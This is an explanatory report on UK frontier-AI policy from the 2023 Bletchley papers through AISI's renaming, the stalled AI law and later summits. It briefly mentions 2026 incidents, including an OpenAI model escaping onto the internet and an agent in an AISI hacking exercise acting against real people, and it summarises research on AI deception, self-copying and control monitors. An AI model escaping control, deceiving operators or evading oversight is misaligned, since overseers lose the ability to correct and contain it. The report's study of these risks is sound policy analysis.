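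The committee's three-year period ends in February 2027, and no harm attributed to AI in Britain has come close to catastrophic. Its dismissal of existential risk has held up less well. The 2026 incidents at AISI and OpenAI were not existential threats, but they showed that the underlying behaviour is no longer only hypothetical.

Ministers had partly replied to the report before it came out. Camrose acknowledged that the "tone" of the government's work had veered between innovation and risk, and hoped to give the two equal emphasis in future. Hogarth said the national security challenge was urgent and had to come before the opportunities. The government published its formal response on 2 May 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models* (2023). The House of Lords did not debate the report until that November, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications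 and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). By then, a general election had brought a change of government.

### Research when critics wanted rules

People who feared a catastrophe largely agreed with the discussion paper's account of it. On LessWrong, a forum where many users worry about advanced AI, the post *UK government publishes frontier AI capabilities and risks* said the paper looked like "a pretty good primer on AI risk", though the poster admitted not having read it all. They objected to what governments proposed to do. The UK government's press release described the main paper as about "the need for further research into AI risk", which is a modest response to a possible catastrophe.

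Shortly before the summit, experts called for an international treaty on AI safety. ContentEngine's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* names Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. It also cites a nine-country poll for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, in which most people in each country shared experts' concerns about controlling future AI systems. Six months after Bletchley, 25 leading AI scientists, including Bengio, wrote in the journal *Science* that governments were still not doing enough, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024). Bengio had reviewed the government's discussion paper, so the disclaimer that it did not represent its reviewers' views mattered in his case.

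The civil society groups at the summit also wanted rules, but for different reasons. Their statement called for independent testing at every stage of development, legal liability when systems cause harm, and regulators with the power to punish companies. They acknowledged that some questions needed more research but said this should not delay action on harms already well documented. Harris also wanted legislation and described American companies' voluntary commitments as a first step. The Lords committee was impatient with talk of extinction, but it wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models and thought it would be "naïve" to rely on a few companies' promises.

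People who disagreed about which risks mattered agreed that research was not enough. The government's best answer was that nobody yet knew how to test for some of the dangers. But rules on disclosing how a model had been tested or on paying compensation did not require that knowledge, so the lack of it was a poor reason to delay them.

### What supporters valued

Donelan's claim that Britain was the first country to formally summarise these risks was partly a politician's boast, but even people who disagreed with her found the papers useful. The Lords committee cited the main paper when discussing the lack of market incentives for safety. It cited Annex B when it concluded that language models would at first make existing crimes easier rather than create new kinds. The committee also praised the summit as "a significant achievement", but in the same paragraph accused ministers of taking too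 narrow a view of safety.

Supporters could also point to the papers' caveats, some of which a campaigner for either side would probably have left out. The government told readers that experts disagreed, and GO-Science recorded the worry that attention might move away from "more immediate and certain risks".

CSIS gave the summit the most considered praise, judging it a substantive contribution to AI governance and the government precise about its subject. It also credited the organisers with making a major effort to rise above strategic competition by including China. But it saw a drawback to the invitation. Discussion of cyber-attacks at Bletchley seemed to be limited to criminals and other non-state groups, while many people working on AI and cybersecurity in Washington saw China as a major concern. CSIS expected the friendly mood to break down over this subject, as it later did in the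 dispute over distillation.

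## How later UK policy used the three headings

The discussion paper's three headings stayed in use after the government that published them left office. But DSIT, the technology department, renamed one in February 2024, three months after the summit, and the AI Safety Institute (AISI) later dropped much of the work another covered.

### "Autonomy risks" in the consultation response

In its white paper of March 2023, the government had left AI to existing regulators and asked the public for comments. DSIT's reply to those comments, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), lists "three broad categories of AI risk: societal harms; misuse risks; and autonomy risks". DSIT had previously called the third category loss of control, according to a footnote that cites the discussion paper.

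The response draws directly on the 2023 papers. At least eleven of its footnotes cite the main paper and three cite Annex A. Another cites Annex B, which DSIT attributed to GO-Science, although the annex names no author. DSIT also promised to publish the full scenarios report "shortly" and published it almost fifteen months later.

DSIT gave no reason for the new name. Loss of control is an outcome and autonomy is a property of a system, so either can exist without the other. An autopilot that lands an aircraft is autonomous, but the pilot can switch it off. A bank whose staff approve whatever a scoring program recommends has handed over control to a program with hardly any autonomy. The new label therefore describes active loss of control, where systems work against people, better than passive loss of control, where people hand over decisions. It may have appealed to officials because testers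 can measure how long an agent works unaided, and using it did not commit them to a view on a danger that the discussion paper had called "hotly disputed".

The description under the new label had hardly changed. DSIT covered both kinds of loss of control and wrote that some people believe future agents may be able to "actively reduce human control and increase their own influence". The negotiators had removed almost the same words from the October draft of the Bletchley Declaration.

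DSIT gave societal harms 22 numbered paragraphs, misuse nine and autonomy risks two, reversing the summit's emphasis. This was mostly because DSIT was describing work already under way. Britain had laws on discrimination, data protection and elections for regulators to apply, but none on AI systems that resist their operators. On autonomy risks, DSIT could cite only AISI's tests and rules it might make later.

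DSIT also moved market concentration, a cross-cutting risk factor in 2023, to societal harms, where it fits better. It added copyright, which the discussion paper had left out, to the same heading after rights holders and AI developers failed to agree on a voluntary code.

#### The argument for binding rules

DSIT wrote that every country would eventually need "some mandatory measures", but that Britain would legislate only when it was confident this was right. It thought the strongest case for new duties concerned developers of highly capable general-purpose models. Different regulators can deal with a hiring tool and a medical tool, but if both tools run on the same biased model, the fault lies with the model's developer, which may be outside both regulators' remits.

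DSIT illustrated this with an invented accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool. The tool runs on a foreign company's model, which was trained on biased employment records, and it rejects a well-qualified applicant. Under equality law, she would usually have to claim against the accountancy firm, which is badly placed to find or fix the fault. DSIT therefore used a societal harm to justify regulating frontier developers. The Labour ministers who took over that July argued for legislation mainly on security grounds.

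### What AISI set out to test

The UK government founded AISI in November 2023 with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. The founding paper cites the discussion paper's account of the risks and gives AISI four areas to evaluate. Three correspond to the headings, and the fourth is the security of AI systems themselves. AISI would not be a regulator, declare any system safe or be responsible for a company's decision to release one.

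Three days after the consultation response, the AI Safety Institute (AISI, 2024) published its approach to evaluations. It wrote that the discussion paper had set out "three key risk areas: misuse, societal impacts, and autonomous systems". Only the first is a heading in the paper. The other two are AISI's own names, and a "societal impact", unlike a societal harm, can be good. AISI's lists changed over the next three years as follows.

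| Date | Misuse | Societal harms | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Cybercrime, biology, chemistry, persuasion, disinformation | Psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, bias, discrimination, democracy | Deceiving operators, self-copying, adapting to intervention |
| February 2024 | Chemical, biological and cyber | Effects on individuals and society, and what people use AI for | Self-copying, persuading or deceiving people, building better AI |
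| October 2024 | Chemical, biological and cyber | Manipulation of beliefs, and whether AI gives safe advice | Agents carrying out sequences of actions |
| Late 2026 (examples) | Cyber | Human influence, societal resilience | Alignment, control, autonomy |

Persuasion is the hardest item to classify. In 2023 it appeared under both misuse and societal impacts, and three months later AISI listed it under autonomous systems. Persuasion by a trusted assistant raises the same difficulty, since AISI can measure whether a model changes people's minds without knowing who would want it to.

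#### The bias tests

In the February 2024 document, AISI also reported two studies of bias. The first repeated earlier research on image generators and found that newer models produced better pictures but kept the stereotypes. In the second, AISI's own, researchers invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model, acting as a friend, recommend a career to each. For a teenager interested in French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less affluent. In the less affluent case, it usually suggested becoming a historian.

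The discussion paper had described this kind of harm, and the researchers had chosen a task where bias could affect what someone earns. This was a good use of a government testing body, because a teenager would see only one recommendation and have nothing to compare it with.

AISI published less on bias after that. It planned to focus its societal work on psychological effects and what people come to believe. Its first published model tests covered cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, according to its *Fourth progress report* of May 2024. In October, it gave manipulation and unsafe advice as its examples of societal impacts. A review of its first year still listed "the impacts on society" among its evaluations.

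### The 2025 action plan and the new name

DSIT published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the new Labour government's first major AI document, in January 2025. Matt Clifford, who had helped to organise the summit, wrote it. Its three goals were better foundations for AI, wider use of it, and British companies at the frontier. Clifford wrote that the risks of investing and preparing too little "seem much greater than the risks from the opposite". The discussion paper had also raised the risk of missing AI's benefits, in its passage on the "overarching risk", but there the cause was a loss of trust. Clifford was concerned that Britain would have too few computers, skilled people and companies of its own.

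DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) accepted the Action Plan's recommendation to keep expanding AISI. The government also promised to consult on a law to protect the country from "critical risks" posed by the next generation of the most powerful models, and said it intended to give AISI a statutory basis. The response does not define "critical risks", use the three headings or cite the 2023 papers.

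On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. He explained the change in a speech in Munich, and ten days later in a statement to Parliament and a letter to the chair of the Commons technology committee. He said that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, that it matched what the public expected of such a body, and that Britain couldn't have the growth it wanted from AI without reducing the dangers.

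#### Whether loss of control survived the change

The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which are forms of misuse. It also announces a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office. Someone who read only the press release might have thought that the government had dropped the third heading. Although the press release cites neither Annex B nor the main paper, its list more closely resembles the annex, where fraud and abuse images were prominent, than the paper, where they were marginal.

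But Technology Secretary Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the institute's scientists also "want to understand how AI could undermine human control". He added that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". This was stronger than anything in the discussion paper, which attributed such fears to "some experts".

In his statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) again raised the possibility of risks "from the models themselves", citing the 2025 edition of the international report chaired by Yoshua Bengio. By then the 2023 paper was sixteen months old and its evidence had never been updated, so the newer report was the obvious source.

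#### What happened to bias

According to the press release, AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle told Parliament that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". This was at best half true for bias, since the government had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among AISI's first evaluation priorities, and AISI had run its own tests a year before. He was right that bias had never been AISI's main work and that AISI had already turned its attention elsewhere.

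It was odd to rule out freedom of speech, because it had not been one of the institute's evaluation areas. Kyle was speaking to allied governments a few weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, and he probably wanted partly to reassure the new American administration, although he did not say so.

Kyle (2025) wrote to the committee that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people who develop remedies for bias, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning methods of checking that AI systems do what their suppliers claim. That work is useful, but it doesn't replace a government team that tests leading models for bias before the public uses them.

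A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* thought the government was signalling that it "no longer sees bias and discrimination as a priority concern". Kyle was citing Bengio's report as a warning about autonomous systems, but the critic pointed out that it also describes well-established harms from bias. Kyle and the critic each said the public was on their side.

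The discussion paper had called discrimination by a model "a kind of alignment problem". AISI still studies why models depart from what their developers intend, so the renaming divided one technical problem between organisations by who is harmed. There is a case for this, since the Equality and Human Rights Commission knows far more about discrimination than a team of machine-learning researchers. But the commission would need access to unreleased models to do what AISI had done.

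### AISI's research and the 2023 list

The AI Security Institute now gives seven examples of its research areas, three of which concern loss of control. Those three closely match the discussion paper's argument that active loss of control requires a system that is disposed to reduce human control and capable of doing so despite countermeasures.

- **Alignment** covers disposition, as researchers ask how reliably AI systems behave as intended.
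- **Autonomy** covers capability, including whether systems can copy themselves, manipulate people and do AI research on their own.
- **Control** covers countermeasures, as researchers look for ways to oversee systems that are "somewhat misaligned".

AISI does not credit the 2023 paper for this division, and other researchers have long worked along similar lines. The similarity still matters because an improvement in any one of the three would reduce the danger. According to the House of Lords Library, the institute's control team designs procedures such as having people audit whatever an AI monitor flags as suspicious. The alignment team funds research into training methods that need little human oversight, because nobody could supervise every action of a very capable system.

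This list covers passive loss of control less. The closest item is societal resilience, which concerns how society copes as critical sectors adopt AI. Only a question about influence on people's views and "individual autonomy" remains from the work on manipulation. The examples don't include bias or jobs.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers more of the 2023 list, including something from all three headings and from the discussion paper's risk factors. Its subjects include hacking, biology, safeguards, open models, political persuasion, emotional reliance on chatbots and the skills a system would need to escape control. The report presents measurements, so it was limited to what AISI had tests for, while the discussion paper could describe risks such as job disruption or excessive dependence on AI before anyone had a way to test for them.

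### Loss of control as a security concern

In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, included loss of control in his annual account of threats to the country. Annex B had left this risk out two years earlier. The House of Lords Library quotes him as wanting to "scope out" the danger that autonomous systems might one day escape human supervision. He said he wasn't forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and that AI might never mean any harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore that danger.

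Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, quoted McCallum in the question that the House of Lords debated in January 2026. The Library's briefing for that debate directly cites Annex A, GO-Science's 2023 paper, to support two points. The first is that nobody knows whether AI systems able to undermine control would do so, and the second is that the damage would depend on a system's powers and objectives.

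The government had also commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how to prepare for a loss of control. In July 2025 RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on a shared definition of loss of control, set criteria for detecting it and plan in advance whom to alert and how to contain it. Officials had been using the term since September 2023, but an emergency team needs a shared definition to decide whether, for example, an agent that leaves its test environment for two hours counts as a loss of control.

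A Central AI Risk Function inside DSIT coordinates work with AISI on AI risks, including loss of control. The department's 2024 consultation response set out plans for a register of AI risks across the whole economy, as a "single source of truth" for regulators and officials. The aim was to find risks that fall between two regulators or outside every regulator's remit.

By 2026 ministers treated loss of control as a normal subject. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, wrote in December 2025 that many experts took it seriously and that it "warrants close attention". By October 2026 he was in the cabinet, and in his speech that month, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he called for machines "that leave us, human beings, in charge". The speech also covers AI's effect on jobs, which he promised to treat as more than a private misfortune for workers, and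 "new social harms" such as AI-made intimate images. These themes resemble the 2023 headings, but that is not evidence that he took them from the paper.

### The promised law

Labour's manifesto in 2024 promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government has not introduced such a law. Its plans changed several times, according to the House of Lords Library:

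- **July 2024:** The King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme for Parliament, repeated the commitment.
- **January 2025:** DSIT promised a consultation, with a delivery date of spring 2025.
- **March 2025:** A minister said the government was still refining its proposals.
- **June 2025:** *The Guardian* reported that ministers had put off a short AI bill in favour of a more comprehensive one in the next session.
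- **December 2025:** Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, told MPs she was thinking of "specific areas where we may need to act" instead of one large bill.

The King's Speech that opened the next session on 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill, as IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) reported. The following month, a peer complained that the government was legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety", according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The peer attributed the hesitation to a fear of impeding growth.

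Ministers did legislate against some harms that people suffer when others use AI. Narayan said he had banned the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. A minister's answer in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* cites new powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make chatbots follow rules on illegal content. Parliament has thus passed laws on individual harms, most of them familiar offences committed with new tools, while an institute that depends on companies' cooperation deals with weapons and loss of control.

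#### Autumn 2026

In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would make it a crime to develop superintelligent AI, restrict precursors to such systems, and oblige the government to seek a global ban. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes the bill's reference to a system's "capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". This wording describes active loss of control, but covers only capability, not disposition. Someone would therefore have to show what a system could do, but a court would not have to decide what it was disposed to do.

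Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI but is 'exploring' targeted action*, reported that ministers did not consider a ban on superintelligent AI the right approach but were open to narrower measures on national security. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, wrote in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. The 2023 papers had not settled the second question either.

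Narayan promised that month to "legislate wherever necessary". He also argued that laws achieve little without people who can enforce them, and gave the example of the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Within days, the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

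A Commons committee wanted much more. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British law:

1. a definition of the harms and of acceptable risk;
2. statutory powers of access to models;
3. independent checks on companies' safety claims;
4. controls on training and internal use, with containment that someone can enforce;
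5. evidence of safety before release;
6. compulsory reporting of incidents;
7. a power to stop a system;
8. stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
9. liability and redress;
10. protection for whistleblowers.

Many of these measures would help with risks under more than one of the 2023 headings, which is an advantage of organising a law by what developers must do instead of by the kind of harm. Controls on training and internal use are the clearest response to the year's incidents, because the agents at AISI and OpenAI caused trouble before or outside any public release. A law that applied only when a company launched a product would not have covered them. The committee also argued that the country will not adopt AI widely unless people trust it, which is a version of the discussion paper's "overarching risk".

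On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of frontier models. He argued that the United States and China develop most of these models, so a British law passed alone might restrict access to them (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). His remarks followed a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and the foreign intelligence service, MI6 (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

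His position is compatible with the October clause, since a power to inspect companies doesn't require them to pass a test before every release. The fear of losing access is also reasonable. The press had reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold their newest models even from AISI, and a company that disliked a testing law could launch in Britain late or not at all. But the argument doesn't apply to everything on the committee's list. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have large offices there. Britain could protect whistleblowers in those offices without another country's agreement and without delaying any model's release.

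## What later summits kept and dropped

Governments have held three more summits since Bletchley Park, in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The organisers dropped "safety" from the title straight away, calling them the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit. But in the statement they agreed in Seoul, ministers described misuse and loss of control more precisely than the Bletchley Declaration had, and it was only nine months later that the countries that signed the Paris statement mentioned neither.

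### Seoul

Britain and South Korea co-chaired the Seoul summit, and two groups of governments signed separate texts. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, the same group that had backed safety testing at Bletchley, issued the Seoul Declaration. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and wrote at length about digital divides, development and linguistic diversity. They recognised that frontier AI developers have a "particular responsibility" but didn't describe any danger the technology might pose.

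Rishi Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, had promoted the same three aims in a joint opinion article before the summit, according to the Korea Economic Institute of America. The wider agenda partly addressed criticism that Bletchley was too narrow. It probably also gave countries without frontier developers more reason to take part.

The dangers appear in the statement that ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the next day. Mexico and New Zealand had joined the signatories since Bletchley, while China, Brazil and Ireland were no longer among them. The ministers described the risks as "severe" rather than catastrophic and gave two examples.

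The first was a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The ministers added chemical weapons to the risks named in the Bletchley Declaration and dropped cyber-attacks. Dropping cyber-attacks looks like a mistake now that models are so good at hacking.

The second was a model with the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. This restored much of what negotiators had cut from the October draft of the Bletchley Declaration. China's absence may have made that easier. The new wording is also less contentious because it describes testable traits and makes no claim about what goals AI systems will have.

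The discussion paper had required both capability and propensity for active loss of control, while the ministers' wording requires only one of them. A model that can copy itself is therefore a concern even if it has never tried to. This is sensible for a warning, since testers can often measure an ability before they know whether a model will use it.

The ministers also wanted to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", almost exactly the phrase Kamala Harris had used in London. But they did not mention bias or disinformation, and they discussed jobs only in terms of retraining.

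The ministers' most ambitious plan was to work out thresholds above which a frontier model's risks would count as severe. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. The ministers had written only of an "ambition" to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

### The companies' safety commitments

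The British and South Korean governments also announced that 16 companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, along with Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out roughly the following procedure.

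1. The company decides at what point a severe risk from its models would be "intolerable".
2. It assesses each frontier model before release, and where appropriate before and during training, to see how close the model is to that point.
3. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and checks whether they bring it down far enough.
4. If no safeguard is good enough, the company does not develop or deploy the model at all.

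Suppose a company sets its limit at a model that would let a biology student produce a known virus. Tests show that its newest model can do this, so the company adds a filter, and experts try to get past it. If they succeed and the filter can't be fixed, the company has promised not to release the model. This commitment is far more specific than anything governments promised at Bletchley.

The weakness of the commitments is that the same company chooses the limit, interprets the tests and judges the filter. It should take advice from its home government and others, but only "as appropriate". The commitments mention misuse but don't list severe risks, so a company could keep its promise without setting any threshold for loss of control. On societal harms, the companies promised only to prioritise research.

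The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the companies defined in almost the same way as the UK government had in 2023. Their definition omits the word "today's", which makes it clear that older models stop being covered as better ones appear.

The companies committed to publishing their safety frameworks before the French summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such policies, so the commitments mainly spread an existing practice to other developers. The UK government added organisations to its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. That figure combines first versions with revisions, so it doesn't show how many of the original 16 met the deadline.

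### How the science report regrouped the risks

The report that governments commissioned at Bletchley replaced the discussion paper's three headings with three new ones. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning those that come from many people and firms adopting AI. Loss of control became a malfunction, listed next to faulty products and bias, while job losses and market concentration became systemic risks. The January 2025 edition kept this arrangement, according to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). The 2026 edition still classed loss of control as a malfunction, but that section covered only active loss of control. Gradual loss of control moved partly to a new section on human autonomy, under systemic risks.

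### Paris

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The organisers divided the work into five themes (AI in the public interest, jobs, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance) and placed safety under trust. The agreed text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), covers access to AI, sustainability, work and international cooperation. The Council of the European Union sent it to member states beforehand.

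The 2025 Paris summit statement has a short passage on safety. The signatories wrote that the benefits of AI depend on trust and safety, praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information. They did not mention frontier AI, biological weapons or human control, and did not include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then.

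Like the 2023 discussion paper, the Paris statement covers labour markets and market concentration, which the Bletchley Declaration left out.

Hamrakura's *AI Action Summit Calls for Human-Centric Approach* (2025) reported that 58 countries, including China, signed, along with the EU and the African Union. The United States and the United Kingdom refused.

Britain and the United States had different reasons for not signing the statement. A British government spokesperson agreed with much of it but said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Britain did join separate Paris agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. The American government gave no detailed explanation, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against excessive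 regulation.

Many observers suspected that Britain's real motive was to stay close to Washington. The government denied this, and its stated reason fits its decision that same week to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

### New Delhi

The AI Impact Summit was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Its declaration has seven themes, including access to AI resources, economic growth, skills, science and energy efficiency. The words "frontier", "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's copy (*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026).

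The declaration's paragraph on "Secure and Trusted AI" comes closest to the Bletchley agenda. In it, the countries recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that allow innovation. They also noted that understanding the "potential security aspects" remains important, but didn't describe any. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, is almost identical to the final text, so negotiators had settled nearly all of the wording before the summit.

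That caution probably explains the long list of supporters, since governments have little reason to refuse a text that identifies no danger and obliges nobody to do anything. The embassy's copy lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave a total of 91. The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all endorsed the declaration. Britain did too, although it had complained that the Paris statement avoided hard questions of national security, a criticism that applies at least as well to New Delhi.

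The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) contrasted India's emphasis on development with the focus on frontier risks at all three earlier summits. That description fits Bletchley and partly fits Seoul, but the Paris summit had already shifted away from frontier risks.

India had good reasons to emphasize access. Bengio and colleagues reported that over half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use AI, compared with under 10% in many poorer countries. The government of one of those poorer countries may reasonably worry more about missing out on AI than about the risks of the next American model. But wider access and frontier risks are connected. The New Delhi declaration encourages open-source AI "where appropriate", although participants in one of the Bletchley roundtables had worried about open release. A summit on access would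 have been a suitable place to discuss that conflict.

### The next summit

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the summit's two priorities as prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as the government's delegate. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

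"Safe use" could mean many things. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, spoke for a coalition of about 40 countries in July 2026 and warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions. Such surveillance is mostly carried out by states, but in 2023 the British had considered misuse only by non-state actors. The Swiss government chose its priorities in August, before an OpenAI model escaped onto the internet in September, but it said it had left the framework open to new developments.

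Rösti was speaking at the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, also in Geneva. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) described the meeting as a discussion of whether AI could benefit everyone without causing catastrophic harm. "Catastrophic", the strongest word in the Bletchley Declaration, was therefore still in use in international diplomacy, though outside the summit series.

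### Whether the Bletchley framing faded or moved

The table shows which of the 2023 terms appear in each text. Words in quotation marks are the nearest equivalents.

| Term | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul leaders | Seoul ministers | Company commitments | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Misuse | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of control | "Issues of control" | No | "Evade human oversight" | No | No | No |
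| Catastrophic | Yes | No | "Severe" | "Severe" | No | No |
| Bias | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Labour | No | No | "Workforce" | No | Yes | "Workforce" |

The framing faded, judging by the declarations alone. No summit text after Seoul mentions misuse or loss of control, and neither Paris nor New Delhi produced the planned shared thresholds. In 2026, governments that had called the risks potentially catastrophic in 2023 endorsed a text that does not contain the word "risk".

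Outside the declarations, though, people kept working on the same risks, often in more detail. The best example is the science report, which Bengio and colleagues narrowed in its 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier, citing the Bletchley Declaration in support. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN scientific panel. The British government had divided the subject in much the same way in September 2023.

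They also added a third requirement for loss of control to the discussion paper's two, which were ability and disposition. People must deploy the system somewhere it has the access and opportunity to cause harm. A customer service chatbot has fewer ways to copy itself than an agent with access to cloud computers. This addition is useful because a company can limit an agent's permissions even if it can't tell what the agent is disposed to do. In the summer of 2026, internet access turned misbehaviour in AISI's hacking exercise into actions against real people.

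In a foreword to the same edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, recommended model evaluations and "dangerous capability thresholds". The declaration his government negotiated that month mentions neither. He evidently thought these risks mattered, but a text for almost 90 governments was not the place to address them.

The third destination was a network of government institutes that test AI models. The leaders in Seoul announced the ambition to form one, and ten members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have since run joint tests, which require them to agree on such details as how to tell whether a model has refused a request in another language. Here too "safety" has gone from the names. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards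 and Innovation in June 2025, and that December the network put measurement, evaluation and science in its own title. (The "International Network of AI for Science Institutions" in the New Delhi declaration is a separate scheme to help researchers use AI.)

The second reading therefore fits misuse and active loss of control better, but the move had a drawback. The science report makes no policy recommendations, the companies set their own thresholds, and the institutes can test only the models they have access to. None of these can replace the joint decision that ministers in Seoul had at least intended to make about how much risk was too much.

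The Bletchley Declaration included bias, but none of the later texts in the table does. The science report covered it in 2024 and 2025 and then dropped it, as AISI already had. The UN panel may take it up. Job losses were absent at Bletchley, but the Paris statement mentions them and every edition of the science report has a section on them.

The Bletchley Declaration is still the only summit text in which the American and Chinese governments both described misuse and loss of control of frontier AI as dangers. China did not sign the detailed Seoul statement, the United States did not sign in Paris, and both endorsed a New Delhi text that names no risks. The advisory panel for the 2026 science report includes nominees from every country that signed at Bletchley except the United States, which had nominated someone for the interim edition.
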